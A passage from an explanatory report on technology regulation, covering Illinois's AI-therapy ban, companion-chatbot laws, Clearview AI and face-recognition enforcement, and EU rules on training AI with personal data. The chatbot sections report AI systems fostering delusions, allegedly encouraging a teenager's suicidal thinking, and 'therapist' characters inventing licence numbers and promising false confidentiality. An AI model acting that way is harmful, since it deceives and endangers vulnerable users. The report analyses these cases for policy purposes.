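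The Daily Herald reports that enforcement will depend on complaints. That is a weak method for this kind of product, because the conversations are private, satisfied users have no reason to complain, and users in serious trouble may be unable to. Advertising is easier to police, since a competitor or a therapists' association can see it. The newspaper also raised the question of whether a company could comply by putting a disclaimer on its website. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the regulator, declined to discuss specific examples.

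The press does not seem to have reported any fines under the Act yet, although the regulator could be handling complaints quietly. The law has still affected companies. The maker of Ash, a mental health chatbot, blocked users in Illinois while it waited for clarity about the rules, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. The law firm Baker Botts advised developers not to market a product as "therapy" unless it will operate only under a licensed professional. A developer could follow that advice by changing the product or only its label.

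Baker Botts expected other states to use the Illinois law as a blueprint. Nevada had already passed a similar ban in June 2025. Other states chose milder rules. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, according to the law firm HeplerBroom. California passed a law in October 2025 against AI products that imply they hold a healthcare licence. The Texas attorney general used existing law to demand information from large technology companies about their chatbots, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

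### Companion chatbots and children

People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or role play. Their makers do not usually call them therapy, so states have needed separate rules for them, mostly to protect children.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. A company that operates one must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

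This is a safety duty more than a ban. California's legislature had also passed a stricter bill, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage things like self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that it might amount to a total ban for minors. The same month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the GUARD Act, which proposed such a ban and would have made companies verify users' ages. In November 2025, the popular companion service Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, before any law required it.

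A company can't treat minors differently without knowing which users are minors, and checking ages may mean collecting identity documents or face scans from adults too. California avoids some of this data collection by applying its extra duties only where the company knows the user's age, but that gives companies a reason not to ask.

### The case for allowing AI therapy

The best evidence against a complete ban comes from Therabot, a generative AI chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to deliver therapy. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 participants access to Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list.

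Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51% on average among people with depression who used the chatbot Therabot, and by 31% among those with anxiety. Users at risk of an eating disorder became 19% less concerned about their weight and body image. Participants also said they could trust Therabot and communicate with it about as well as with a human professional.

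These percentages measure how much users changed from the start of the trial, and some of them would have improved anyway. The comparison with a waiting list accounts for that, but not for the placebo effect, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while people with a new app may feel better from the attention. The FDA therefore normally expects a sham or active comparison for psychiatric products. The trial was also short, and staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger, which a cheap commercial app might not do. The result is promising enough to justify a larger trial against a convincing sham, but it would probably not be enough for FDA authorisation.

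Therabot's makers could not offer it directly to the public in Illinois even if that larger trial succeeded. This might keep a useful treatment from many people. According to the FDA's briefing paper, 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness, and they often do not get consistent treatment. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, similarly argues that costly FDA regulation of mental health chatbots would keep simple tools from people who are looking for help and do not need medical advice.

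Supporters of the ban can answer that very few products resemble Therabot. The FDA said in November 2025 that it had authorised no AI device for mental health, and that most mental health apps on sale are wellness products it has never reviewed. The Consumer Federation of America led a coalition that complained to regulators in all 50 states about "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. According to the complaint, the characters impersonated licensed therapists, made up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. A distressed user can't easily tell such a character from a well-tested product. A complete ban at least gives people in Illinois the simple rule that no chatbot is a therapist.

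### Harms from chatbots that nobody sells as therapy

Much of the reported harm involves general-purpose products. Axios, citing The New York Times, describes users who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, including one who took ketamine after ChatGPT told him to. Reports like these can't show how often this happens or how many of the users would have become ill anyway. Some psychologists distinguish "AI-induced psychosis" from cases where a chatbot worsens an existing illness.

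The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his confidant and encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

The Illinois ban probably does little about such cases. OpenAI does not advertise ChatGPT as therapy, and a schoolchild who starts using it for homework is not seeking therapy. The Act also forbids providing therapy, and its definition of therapeutic communication includes reassurance and empathy, so its wording could in principle cover a general chatbot. But that definition applies only to a "clinical or professional setting", not to a teenager using a chatbot at home.

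Federal regulators have left the same gap. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss AI for mental health, their chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on widely available generative AI tools (FDA, 2025). It concerned products that their makers intend for mental health conditions. A company that tests its chatbot on depressed patients and says so needs authorisation, but a chatbot that far more depressed people use may not need it if its maker says nothing about depression.

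### Whether the ban moves people to other chatbots

General chatbots already handle a very large number of personal conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified 1.9% of consumer messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so this share comes to about 340 million messages a week. Not all of the people sending them were in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

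No published study seems to have tracked what Illinois users did after Ash blocked them. Some may have found a human therapist, used a meditation app or given up. But at least some very likely switched to a general chatbot, because ChatGPT is free, many people already have it on their phones, and it will discuss anxiety with anyone who brings it up.

Whether those users are worse off depends on how the two products compare. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes a warning from Therabot's researchers that companion chatbots are "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". Reason points out that purpose-built apps such as Ash and Wysa use advice from clinicians. That doesn't prove that they work, and marketing a product as a therapist may also lead people to rely on it for longer. General chatbots have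 improved too. Reason reports that Anthropic has worked with ThroughLine, a crisis support company, on how Claude handles sensitive conversations, and Axios reports that OpenAI told ChatGPT to help users weigh personal decisions instead of just answering yes or no.

To reduce this displacement, a state could regulate how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, whatever the maker calls its product. California's duty to respond to suicidal thoughts is closer to this, since it depends on what a chatbot can do, not on whether anyone sells it as therapy. A company can check its compliance by testing the chatbot on simulated users, and a regulator could do the same without waiting for a complaint. But such a duty would still let people use an untested chatbot as a therapist, which Illinois set out to prevent.

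## Face recognition

Face recognition software is a specialised system, and governments have tried to restrict it in two ways. European regulators and an Illinois law limit the collection of facial data. San Francisco and other American cities limit the technology's uses by forbidding their own police to use it.

### How the software matches a face

Face recognition software first finds a face in a photograph and straightens it. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers, often several hundred. During training, developers adjust the network until it produces similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. To compare two faces, the software calculates how similar their templates are and reports a match if the similarity is above a chosen threshold.

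A phone that unlocks for its owner's face makes one comparison. Police with a picture of an unknown suspect need to compare it with everyone in a database, and each comparison is another chance for a mistake.

Suppose face recognition software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons (its false-match rate). A stranger who tries to unlock someone else's phone will almost certainly fail. But when the police search a database of one million faces, the software makes a million comparisons and returns about ten wrong people. If the suspect is in the database, the police get about 11 candidates, one of whom is right. If the suspect isn't there, every candidate is wrong, and the results look much the same.

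Live cameras multiply the comparisons again. If 50,000 people walk past a camera and the software checks each against a watchlist of 1,000, it makes 50 million comparisons and raises about 500 false alarms.

Police can raise the threshold, but then the software misses more of the people they are looking for, especially in dark or blurred pictures. Many systems instead rank the most similar faces and leave the choice to an analyst. The best algorithms now have false match rates far below one in 100,000 on clear photographs, but databases have grown too. A search of 60 billion images would return fewer than one wrong image on average only if the rate were below one in 60 billion.

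The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that many falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

### Clearview AI and the European fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, built its database with crawlers, programs that find and copy images of faces on public websites, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The company says it has more than 60 billion images, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the websites they came from. The results can reveal a person's name, relationships, politics and religion, according to the Seventh Circuit's *In re* (2026),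 a US appeals court ruling on the company.

Few people had heard of Clearview before The New York Times exposed it in January 2020. Its early customers included private companies such as the department store Macy's. The Austrian privacy group noyb also lists Walmart and Bank of America.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, a face template is biometric data, which companies may process only on narrow grounds such as explicit consent. Posting a holiday photograph online does not amount to consent. France's regulator ordered Clearview in December 2021 to stop and to delete its data within two months, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. Fines followed:

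| Country | Announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the order | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

These fines total €95.7 million, and Clearview appears to have paid none of it. The EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023), a notice from the board that coordinates EU data protection authorities, records that the company sent France no proof of compliance. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that Italy's fine was still unpaid in spring 2025 and that Italians' data was still on Clearview's servers. Solomon (2025), an investigative outlet, found the same pattern across Europe.

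Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). So far it has proved unenforceable. The Dutch regulator cannot send a bailiff to New York, and a spokesperson said in Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) that it cannot switch off Clearview's servers because they are all outside the EU. Guido Scorza of the Italian regulator hoped that an American judge might enforce the fine once the US authorities had formally notified Clearview of it, but complained that there was no international convention to rely on.

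Clearview AI also had little to lose in Europe, where it had never fully launched. Its customers are now American federal and state agencies and their contractors. Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was already using Clearview before it sought six accounts for missing-person investigations.

Even a cooperative company would struggle to carry out the deletion orders. A template does not record where somebody lives, so Clearview would have to guess from the websites and captions. A regulator without access to the servers could not check the result.

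The regulators have had more success deterring potential customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview. The Dutch regulator banned its use in the Netherlands and warned organisations of "hefty fines", according to Fortune (2024). European faces stayed in the database, but few European organisations can search it without risking a fine.

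In October 2025, noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to open a criminal case, which could make Clearview's managers personally liable and expose them to arrest if they travel to Europe. Neither depends on finding company assets in the EU. The AI Act also bans this kind of scraping, but a fine under it would be just as hard to collect.

### The British dispute over jurisdiction

Britain is the exception, because Clearview challenged the regulator there. The ICO fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. UK law applies to a foreign company if its data processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. A first tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction.

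The Upper Tribunal reversed most of that ruling in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges concluded that Clearview's processing relates to monitoring UK residents, and that selling to foreign police forces does not put the company outside UK law.

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal over three days in October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the dispute based on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors anybody. If only its customers do, the judges must decide whether Clearview's work is closely enough related to that monitoring, and whether the company is exempt from the law because those customers are foreign states. Privacy International argues that only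 governments, not private suppliers, can claim that kind of exemption.

The court does not seem to have ruled yet. If the ICO wins, the case will go back to the first tribunal, which still has to decide whether the fine and the notice were justified. More than four years after the fine, the British courts have settled only part of the argument about who may judge Clearview. The company could lose more than the £7.5 million fine, because it argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

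### Settlements under Illinois law

Illinois can have its privacy law enforced against American companies in American courts. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they scan a person's face geometry. Residents can sue without waiting for a regulator, for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. Facebook settled a case under the Act for $650 million, Google for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million.

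Clearview could not have paid damages on that scale. Illinois has about 12.7 million residents. If the database held the faces of half of them, damages at the lower rate would exceed $6 billion. The company's estimated value in January 2024 was $225 million, and a mediator who had seen its accounts said it could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions.

The first settlement, with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in May 2022, therefore restricted Clearview's conduct. It mainly limited who could use the database, although the lawsuit was about collecting the data. Clearview accepted a permanent order not to give private parties access to the database unless it complied with the Act. It also agreed to stop serving Illinois agencies and police for five years, and to let Illinois residents opt out by sending in a photograph of themselves. The images of everyone who did not opt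 out stayed in the database.

A separate class action, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face is in the database, led to a more unusual agreement. The class would get the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million at that valuation, if the company went public or was sold. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue over a certain period. The agreement would put no new limits on the company's business.

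Two members of the class objected, with help from Public Citizen, a consumer group. They argued that the deal made the victims' compensation depend on the growth of the business they had sued to stop. Defenders of the deal replied that the realistic alternative was bankruptcy, with little or no money for anyone.

The Seventh Circuit cancelled the deal in July 2026 because nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would receive the least. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everybody else one. The judges saw no inherent problem with paying victims in equity or letting the scraping continue, and noted that the objectors had not pointed to any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate. The case is now back in the lower court.

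After those large settlements, Illinois lawmakers weakened the law in 2024 by limiting each person to one award for repeated scans of the same kind. An employee who clocked in by face scan twice a day for 250 days could in theory have claimed $500,000 at the lower rate before the change, but only $1,000 after it. A federal appeals court applied the change to older cases in 2026, and lawyers expect this to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

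### Orders to delete the model

A company that deletes unlawfully collected photographs may still keep a model it trained on them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has in some cases ordered companies to delete the model too.

The FTC's first such order in face recognition was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition in the app and had used their photographs to develop software that it sold to other businesses. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, face templates made without users' express consent, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model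 that used none of the Ever photographs, and it continued to sell face recognition.

The FTC went further with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. In one case the agency described, the system matched a single person's picture more than 900 times over five days, in more than 130 stores across the country. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that limited both its use of the technology and its data. The company could not use face recognition for surveillance for five years, and it had to delete the images it had collected and any models it had built from them.

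Such an order takes away what a company gained by breaking the rules. It also avoids the difficult technical job of removing some people's data from a trained model, because the company deletes the whole model. But a company with other photographs can train a replacement, as Paravision did, so its main loss is time and money rather than the technology.

Clearview's database matters more than its model. If the company deleted only its network, it could run the same photographs through another one and rebuild the templates. Without the photographs and templates, its software would still work but would have no faces to search. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against Clearview seeking such deletions.

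### City bans on police use

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). More than a dozen cities followed, including Boston and Portland, Oregon. San Francisco's ban does not cover private businesses, the airport or the port (Ellis, *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*).

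City officers also may not ask another agency to run a search for them, but they may keep information they did not request, which leaves an obvious way around the ban. In 2020, according to Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches*, San Francisco police sent neighbouring agencies a bulletin that showed a suspect's picture and asked for help, and a regional intelligence centre ran the picture through face recognition. Chesa Boudin, then the city's district attorney, later said that such flyers gave officers plausible deniability. Prosecutors became cautious about filing charges where they suspected a hidden search, according to FindBiometrics' *Police circumvent FRT bans by asking neighbors for help*.

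The Washington Post examined police documents in 2024 and found that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* reports that officers in Austin, Texas, had made 13 requests to a neighbouring department. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that San Francisco's police later admitted to getting round the ban six times, and that a non-profit group sued.

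San Francisco's ban seems to have reduced face searches, although SFist's *Report SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban by Just Farming Requests Out* (2024) suggested that it "may have been a sham". New York's police, who have no such ban, handled 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019. At the same rate per resident, San Francisco's police would have handled about 1,000 a year. Officers may well have hidden some searches, but unless they hid hundreds every year, the ban made more than a little difference.

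Other places later loosened their restrictions. Virginia largely stopped local police from using face recognition in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 but, after a rise in violent crime, began letting the police request searches for serious offences in mid-2022. Politico examined the first year of requests and found that nine of the 15 searches produced no match and three of the other six pointed to the wrong person. The city's police also received live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras, although the rules for requesting searches were not written with such alerts in mind. The police chief paused the alerts in 2025, shortly before The Washington Post reported on them.

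### Crime, wrongful arrests and surveillance

Police value the technology because it gives them a name when they have only a picture. New York's searches in 2019 produced 2,510 possible matches, including some in 68 murder cases. The trial judge in the Clearview class action noted that the company's database had helped solve crimes and clear people wrongly accused. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) announced that an operation with a child protection group had located 34 missing children and teenagers. This is the company's own account, and such operations also involve plenty of ordinary detective work, so it is hard to know how many of the 34 depended on a face search.

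No study seems to have measured how the city bans affected crime. The closest evidence is a study of adoption by Thaddeus Johnson, a criminologist at Georgia State University, and colleagues. They compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that violent crime, including homicide, fell in cities whose police adopted face recognition relative to those whose police did not. But departments that buy face recognition often buy other things in the same years, such as more cameras, and a statistical comparison can't fully separate their effects. Solving even a few more murders could still matter a great deal.

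The harm to people the software wrongly identifies is easier to document, though not to count. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches, after a search matched a poor surveillance image to his old driving licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. By January 2025, The Washington Post had found at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States. The true number is probably higher, because police often do not tell defendants that they used face recognition.

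Williams's arrest shows how a search of a large database can lead a careful witness to pick the wrong person. The search selects, from millions of people, those who look most like the suspect. If the police then put one of those photographs in a line-up, the witness may well choose it because of that resemblance. The witness's choice seems to confirm the face match, but it mostly repeats the same evidence. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police may not arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

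Many police leaders would accept rules like Detroit's, which treat a match as a tip. But the civil-liberties case for a complete ban doesn't depend on the software making errors. San Francisco's supervisors warned in the ordinance of racial injustice and of "continuous government monitoring". More accurate software would make the danger of monitoring worse, since police could reliably identify everybody at a demonstration or outside a clinic. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* that Clearview has since built a prototype that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates. Those who support police use of face recognition answer that a city can require a warrant and keep a log of searches. Opponents doubt that officers would follow such rules, and can cite the hidden searches in San Francisco.

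### Which people each limit can reach

Clearview's software can reveal a protester's identity or help put an innocent person in jail. A ban on AGI or superintelligence would not cover it, because it would rank near the bottom of any scale of generality.

Europe's limit on personal data failed because Clearview and its servers were out of reach. Illinois could reach the company, but Clearview had too little money for damages to work as they did against Facebook. San Francisco's limit on use seems to have worked better because it binds city employees, whose records journalists and campaigners can request. Officers got around it where they could turn to colleagues it did not cover.

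Banning police use of face recognition can't replace limits on personal data, or vice versa, even if everyone obeys the rules. Under a police ban, Clearview would still have San Franciscans' faces and could sell searches to federal agents in the city. Police could still search mugshots and driving licence photos if all scraped photographs were deleted, and a search of that kind led Detroit police to arrest Williams.

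## Training AI on personal data in the EU

Clearview AI could ignore European regulators because it had almost no business in Europe, but OpenAI had millions of users there. When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, it blocked ChatGPT in Italy and began negotiating.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Garante based its order on the GDPR and gave four main grounds:

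- OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data or why.
- It had no apparent legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models.
- ChatGPT made false statements about real people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

The authority also cited a recent bug that had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details.

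In April, the Garante listed what OpenAI would have to change. The company published a fuller privacy notice, let users keep their chats out of training, and gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It also asked Italian users to confirm their age. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April. It did not have to delete or retrain a model, so whatever ChatGPT had learned about Italians stayed in it.

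In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The regulator found that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had failed to report the bug to it. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. The threat of losing a market seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour more than the fine did.

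### What the suspension cost programmers

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky used the suspension as a natural experiment. They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professionals in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere to remove the effect of anything that happened across Europe that week.

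Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Compared with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same trend before the order, Italians searched more for tools that get around internet blocks and made more use of one of them, Tor. Many programmers probably recovered because they had regained access to ChatGPT.

Some of the lost time probably went on finding a way around the block, so the loss doesn't show that ChatGPT was doing half of their work. Another paper by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and reports more mixed results. Experienced programmers did less of their routine work during the suspension, but the output of less experienced ones briefly rose in quantity and quality. Programmers depend on AI far more today, so a similar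 block would probably disrupt their work more.

### Purpose, quantity and legal basis

*The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) explains that the GDPR prohibits using personal data without a legal basis. Consent is one, but a developer that copies billions of web pages can't ask everybody mentioned on them. Most private developers therefore rely on legitimate interest, which does not require consent.

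Developers must also respect purpose limitation and data minimisation. Data minimisation means that an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, suggests that developers minimise data by considering artificial data first, setting precise criteria for what they collect, and skipping websites that clearly object to scraping.

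The EDPB sets out three conditions for relying on legitimate interest as a legal basis. The developer must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

Suppose a phone company wants to train a model on ten years of chats between customers and its support staff. It first has to comply with purpose limitation, the GDPR rule against using personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose it was collected for. Customers wrote to get a bill corrected or a phone repaired. A chatbot that answers the same sort of question is fairly close to that purpose, but a general-purpose model for sale to other companies is not. A legitimate interest in training the model would not permit an incompatible use, because the GDPR treats legal basis and purpose limitation as separate requirements.

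The phone company would easily meet the first condition, since answering customers faster is a lawful aim. To meet the necessity condition, it would probably have to shrink the dataset, because chats about prices from ten years ago are useless to a support bot, as are customers' names and account numbers.

The outcome of the balancing test is harder to predict. A customer who disputed a bill in 2017 did not expect the chat to be used to train an AI model, and may have mentioned a divorce or a relative's debts. Many former customers have changed their email addresses and would never hear about the plan. The company could improve its chances by deleting private details from the chats, announcing the plan months ahead, letting people object, and testing whether the finished model repeats anything private. The support bot would probably pass with those safeguards, but selling all ten years of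 raw chats to an AI developer would almost certainly fail.

Some customers will also have said they missed a payment because they were in hospital. Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids the use of data about health, religion, politics and other sensitive matters. Legitimate interest does not lift that ban, so the company would need a separate exception, such as explicit consent.

### The regulators' opinion and the Cologne ruling

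European regulators disagreed about how to apply these rules to AI, so Ireland's authority asked the EDPB for an opinion. In Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can justify training if the developer passes the three-step test.

The opinion also covers whether a trained model itself contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, through an attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant. The GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model. If a model is not anonymous, people keep their rights over what it holds about them, and a regulator that finds the training unlawful may order the company to delete the model. Barczentewicz (2026) complains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the opinion resolved little and left regulators broad discretion.

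In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test to Meta's plan to train AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. A consumer association had asked the court to stop the training, which was due to start late that month. The court refused on 23 May. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would work as well, because training takes large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full.

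In the balancing test, the court gave weight to Meta's safeguards. The company would use only posts that search engines could already find, and would remove names, email addresses and postal addresses. Users could object or make their own posts private. Those options do not help people who appear in somebody else's posts, and the judges acknowledged that the data would include information about third parties, some of them children. The court also had to interpret Article 9 narrowly, because millions of public posts are bound to contain sensitive details. This was a summary ruling, and courts elsewhere may decide differently.

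### Article 88bis

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle the matter by amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the package was pitched as saving €5 billion by 2029. The AI Act amendments went through a separate legislative process and are already law.

The Commission's Article 88c would have recognised legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI. In return, people would have gained an unconditional right to object, whereas the GDPR's ordinary rule, Article 21, lets a company refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds.

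The Council, which represents the member states, at first rejected the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the refusal in April 2026 and noted that the EU's two data protection bodies had supported the idea if safeguards were added.

Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* that a compromise text of 21 May again suggested that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest. The passage was in a recital, which guides interpretation but does not bind like an article. Barczentewicz points out that the Council had also removed the unconditional right to object, so both halves of the bargain were gone.

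Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and put the rule back into an article, now numbered 88bis. The Council approved it on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) summarises the text:

- Companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system or model.
- Safeguards and the Article 21 right to object apply to all such processing, whatever its legal basis.
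- Sensitive data may be in the training material only incidentally. A company that finds it must delete it or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

AI developers have therefore regained what the original bargain gave them, but the public appears to have regained only the ordinary right to object.

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the vote a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The privacy group argues that processing "in the context of AI" would become lawful almost automatically, even for decades-old messages and for people who never used an AI product. It considers the listed safeguards empty because they would apply anyway. It also expects the main beneficiaries to be large American companies, since few European ones have comparable data or capital. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teaching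 unions, objects to the use of students' and teachers' data.

The Council's case is mainly economic. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, as saying the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Industry groups want predictability. *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), written while the rule was still in a recital, argued that a recital leaves businesses uncertain and could be interpreted differently across countries. Barczentewicz adds that anyone who trains on the web cannot avoid collecting some sensitive data, so lawmakers have to say what happens to it.

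noyb probably overstates how much would change. KIberblick points out that the balancing test remains, because it is part of the legal basis to which the new article refers. The phone company would still have to justify using its old chats, and a regulator could still refuse. But noyb is right that the safeguards add little where a company relies on legitimate interest, since the right to object already applies there. The new article would mostly confirm what the EDPB and the Cologne court had already accepted. It might still tip borderline cases, because a company could cite an article in which lawmakers had singled out AI as a legitimate interest.

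noyb lists Germany among the supporters, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany probably supported the AI article but objected to other parts of the package. It had complained about cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, but according to noyb's *KI* (2026), it had proposed going further on AI by cutting people's rights to information and correction.

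The rules will not change until the European Parliament agrees its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and then negotiates a final text with the Council. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in October that the camps in Parliament were still far apart.

### India's different rule

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no general ground of legitimate interest. Companies may process personal data only with consent or for one of a list of "legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies and employment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats these uses separately from consent. Training AI is not on the list, so an Indian phone company would need its customers' consent to train a chatbot on their data. It could not argue instead that its interest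 in a better chatbot outweighs their rights.

But India's Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves. A developer could train on an Indian's public blog without consent, whereas in the EU the same training would have to pass the three-step test. India's law is stricter than the EU's about private records but much looser about the open web, where general-purpose models get most of their data. The Act's main duties do not start until 2027.

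### Keeping personal data out of a model

A developer can try to remove personal data before training. Filters find email addresses and card numbers by their format, and other software detects names and faces. This is fairly cheap and may reduce performance only slightly. Hong and colleagues report that the curators of the CommonPool image dataset got similar results from models trained with and without blurred faces.

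Filters miss a lot of personal data, though. In the curators' own test, the free tool they chose detected about 91% of faces, and a commercial one detected about 94%. Missing one face in eleven is a serious failure in a dataset of billions of images. Hong and colleagues also found credit card and passport numbers that the filters had missed. Text is even harder to filter than images. A filter can delete a dentist's name and phone number, but it will probably keep the phrase "the only dentist in our village", which identifies the dentist just as well to anyone who lives there.

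After training, developers can test what a model has memorised by giving it the beginning of a passage from the training data and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models reproduced passages that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages that appeared once. Removing duplicates before training is therefore one of the cheapest ways to reduce memorisation.

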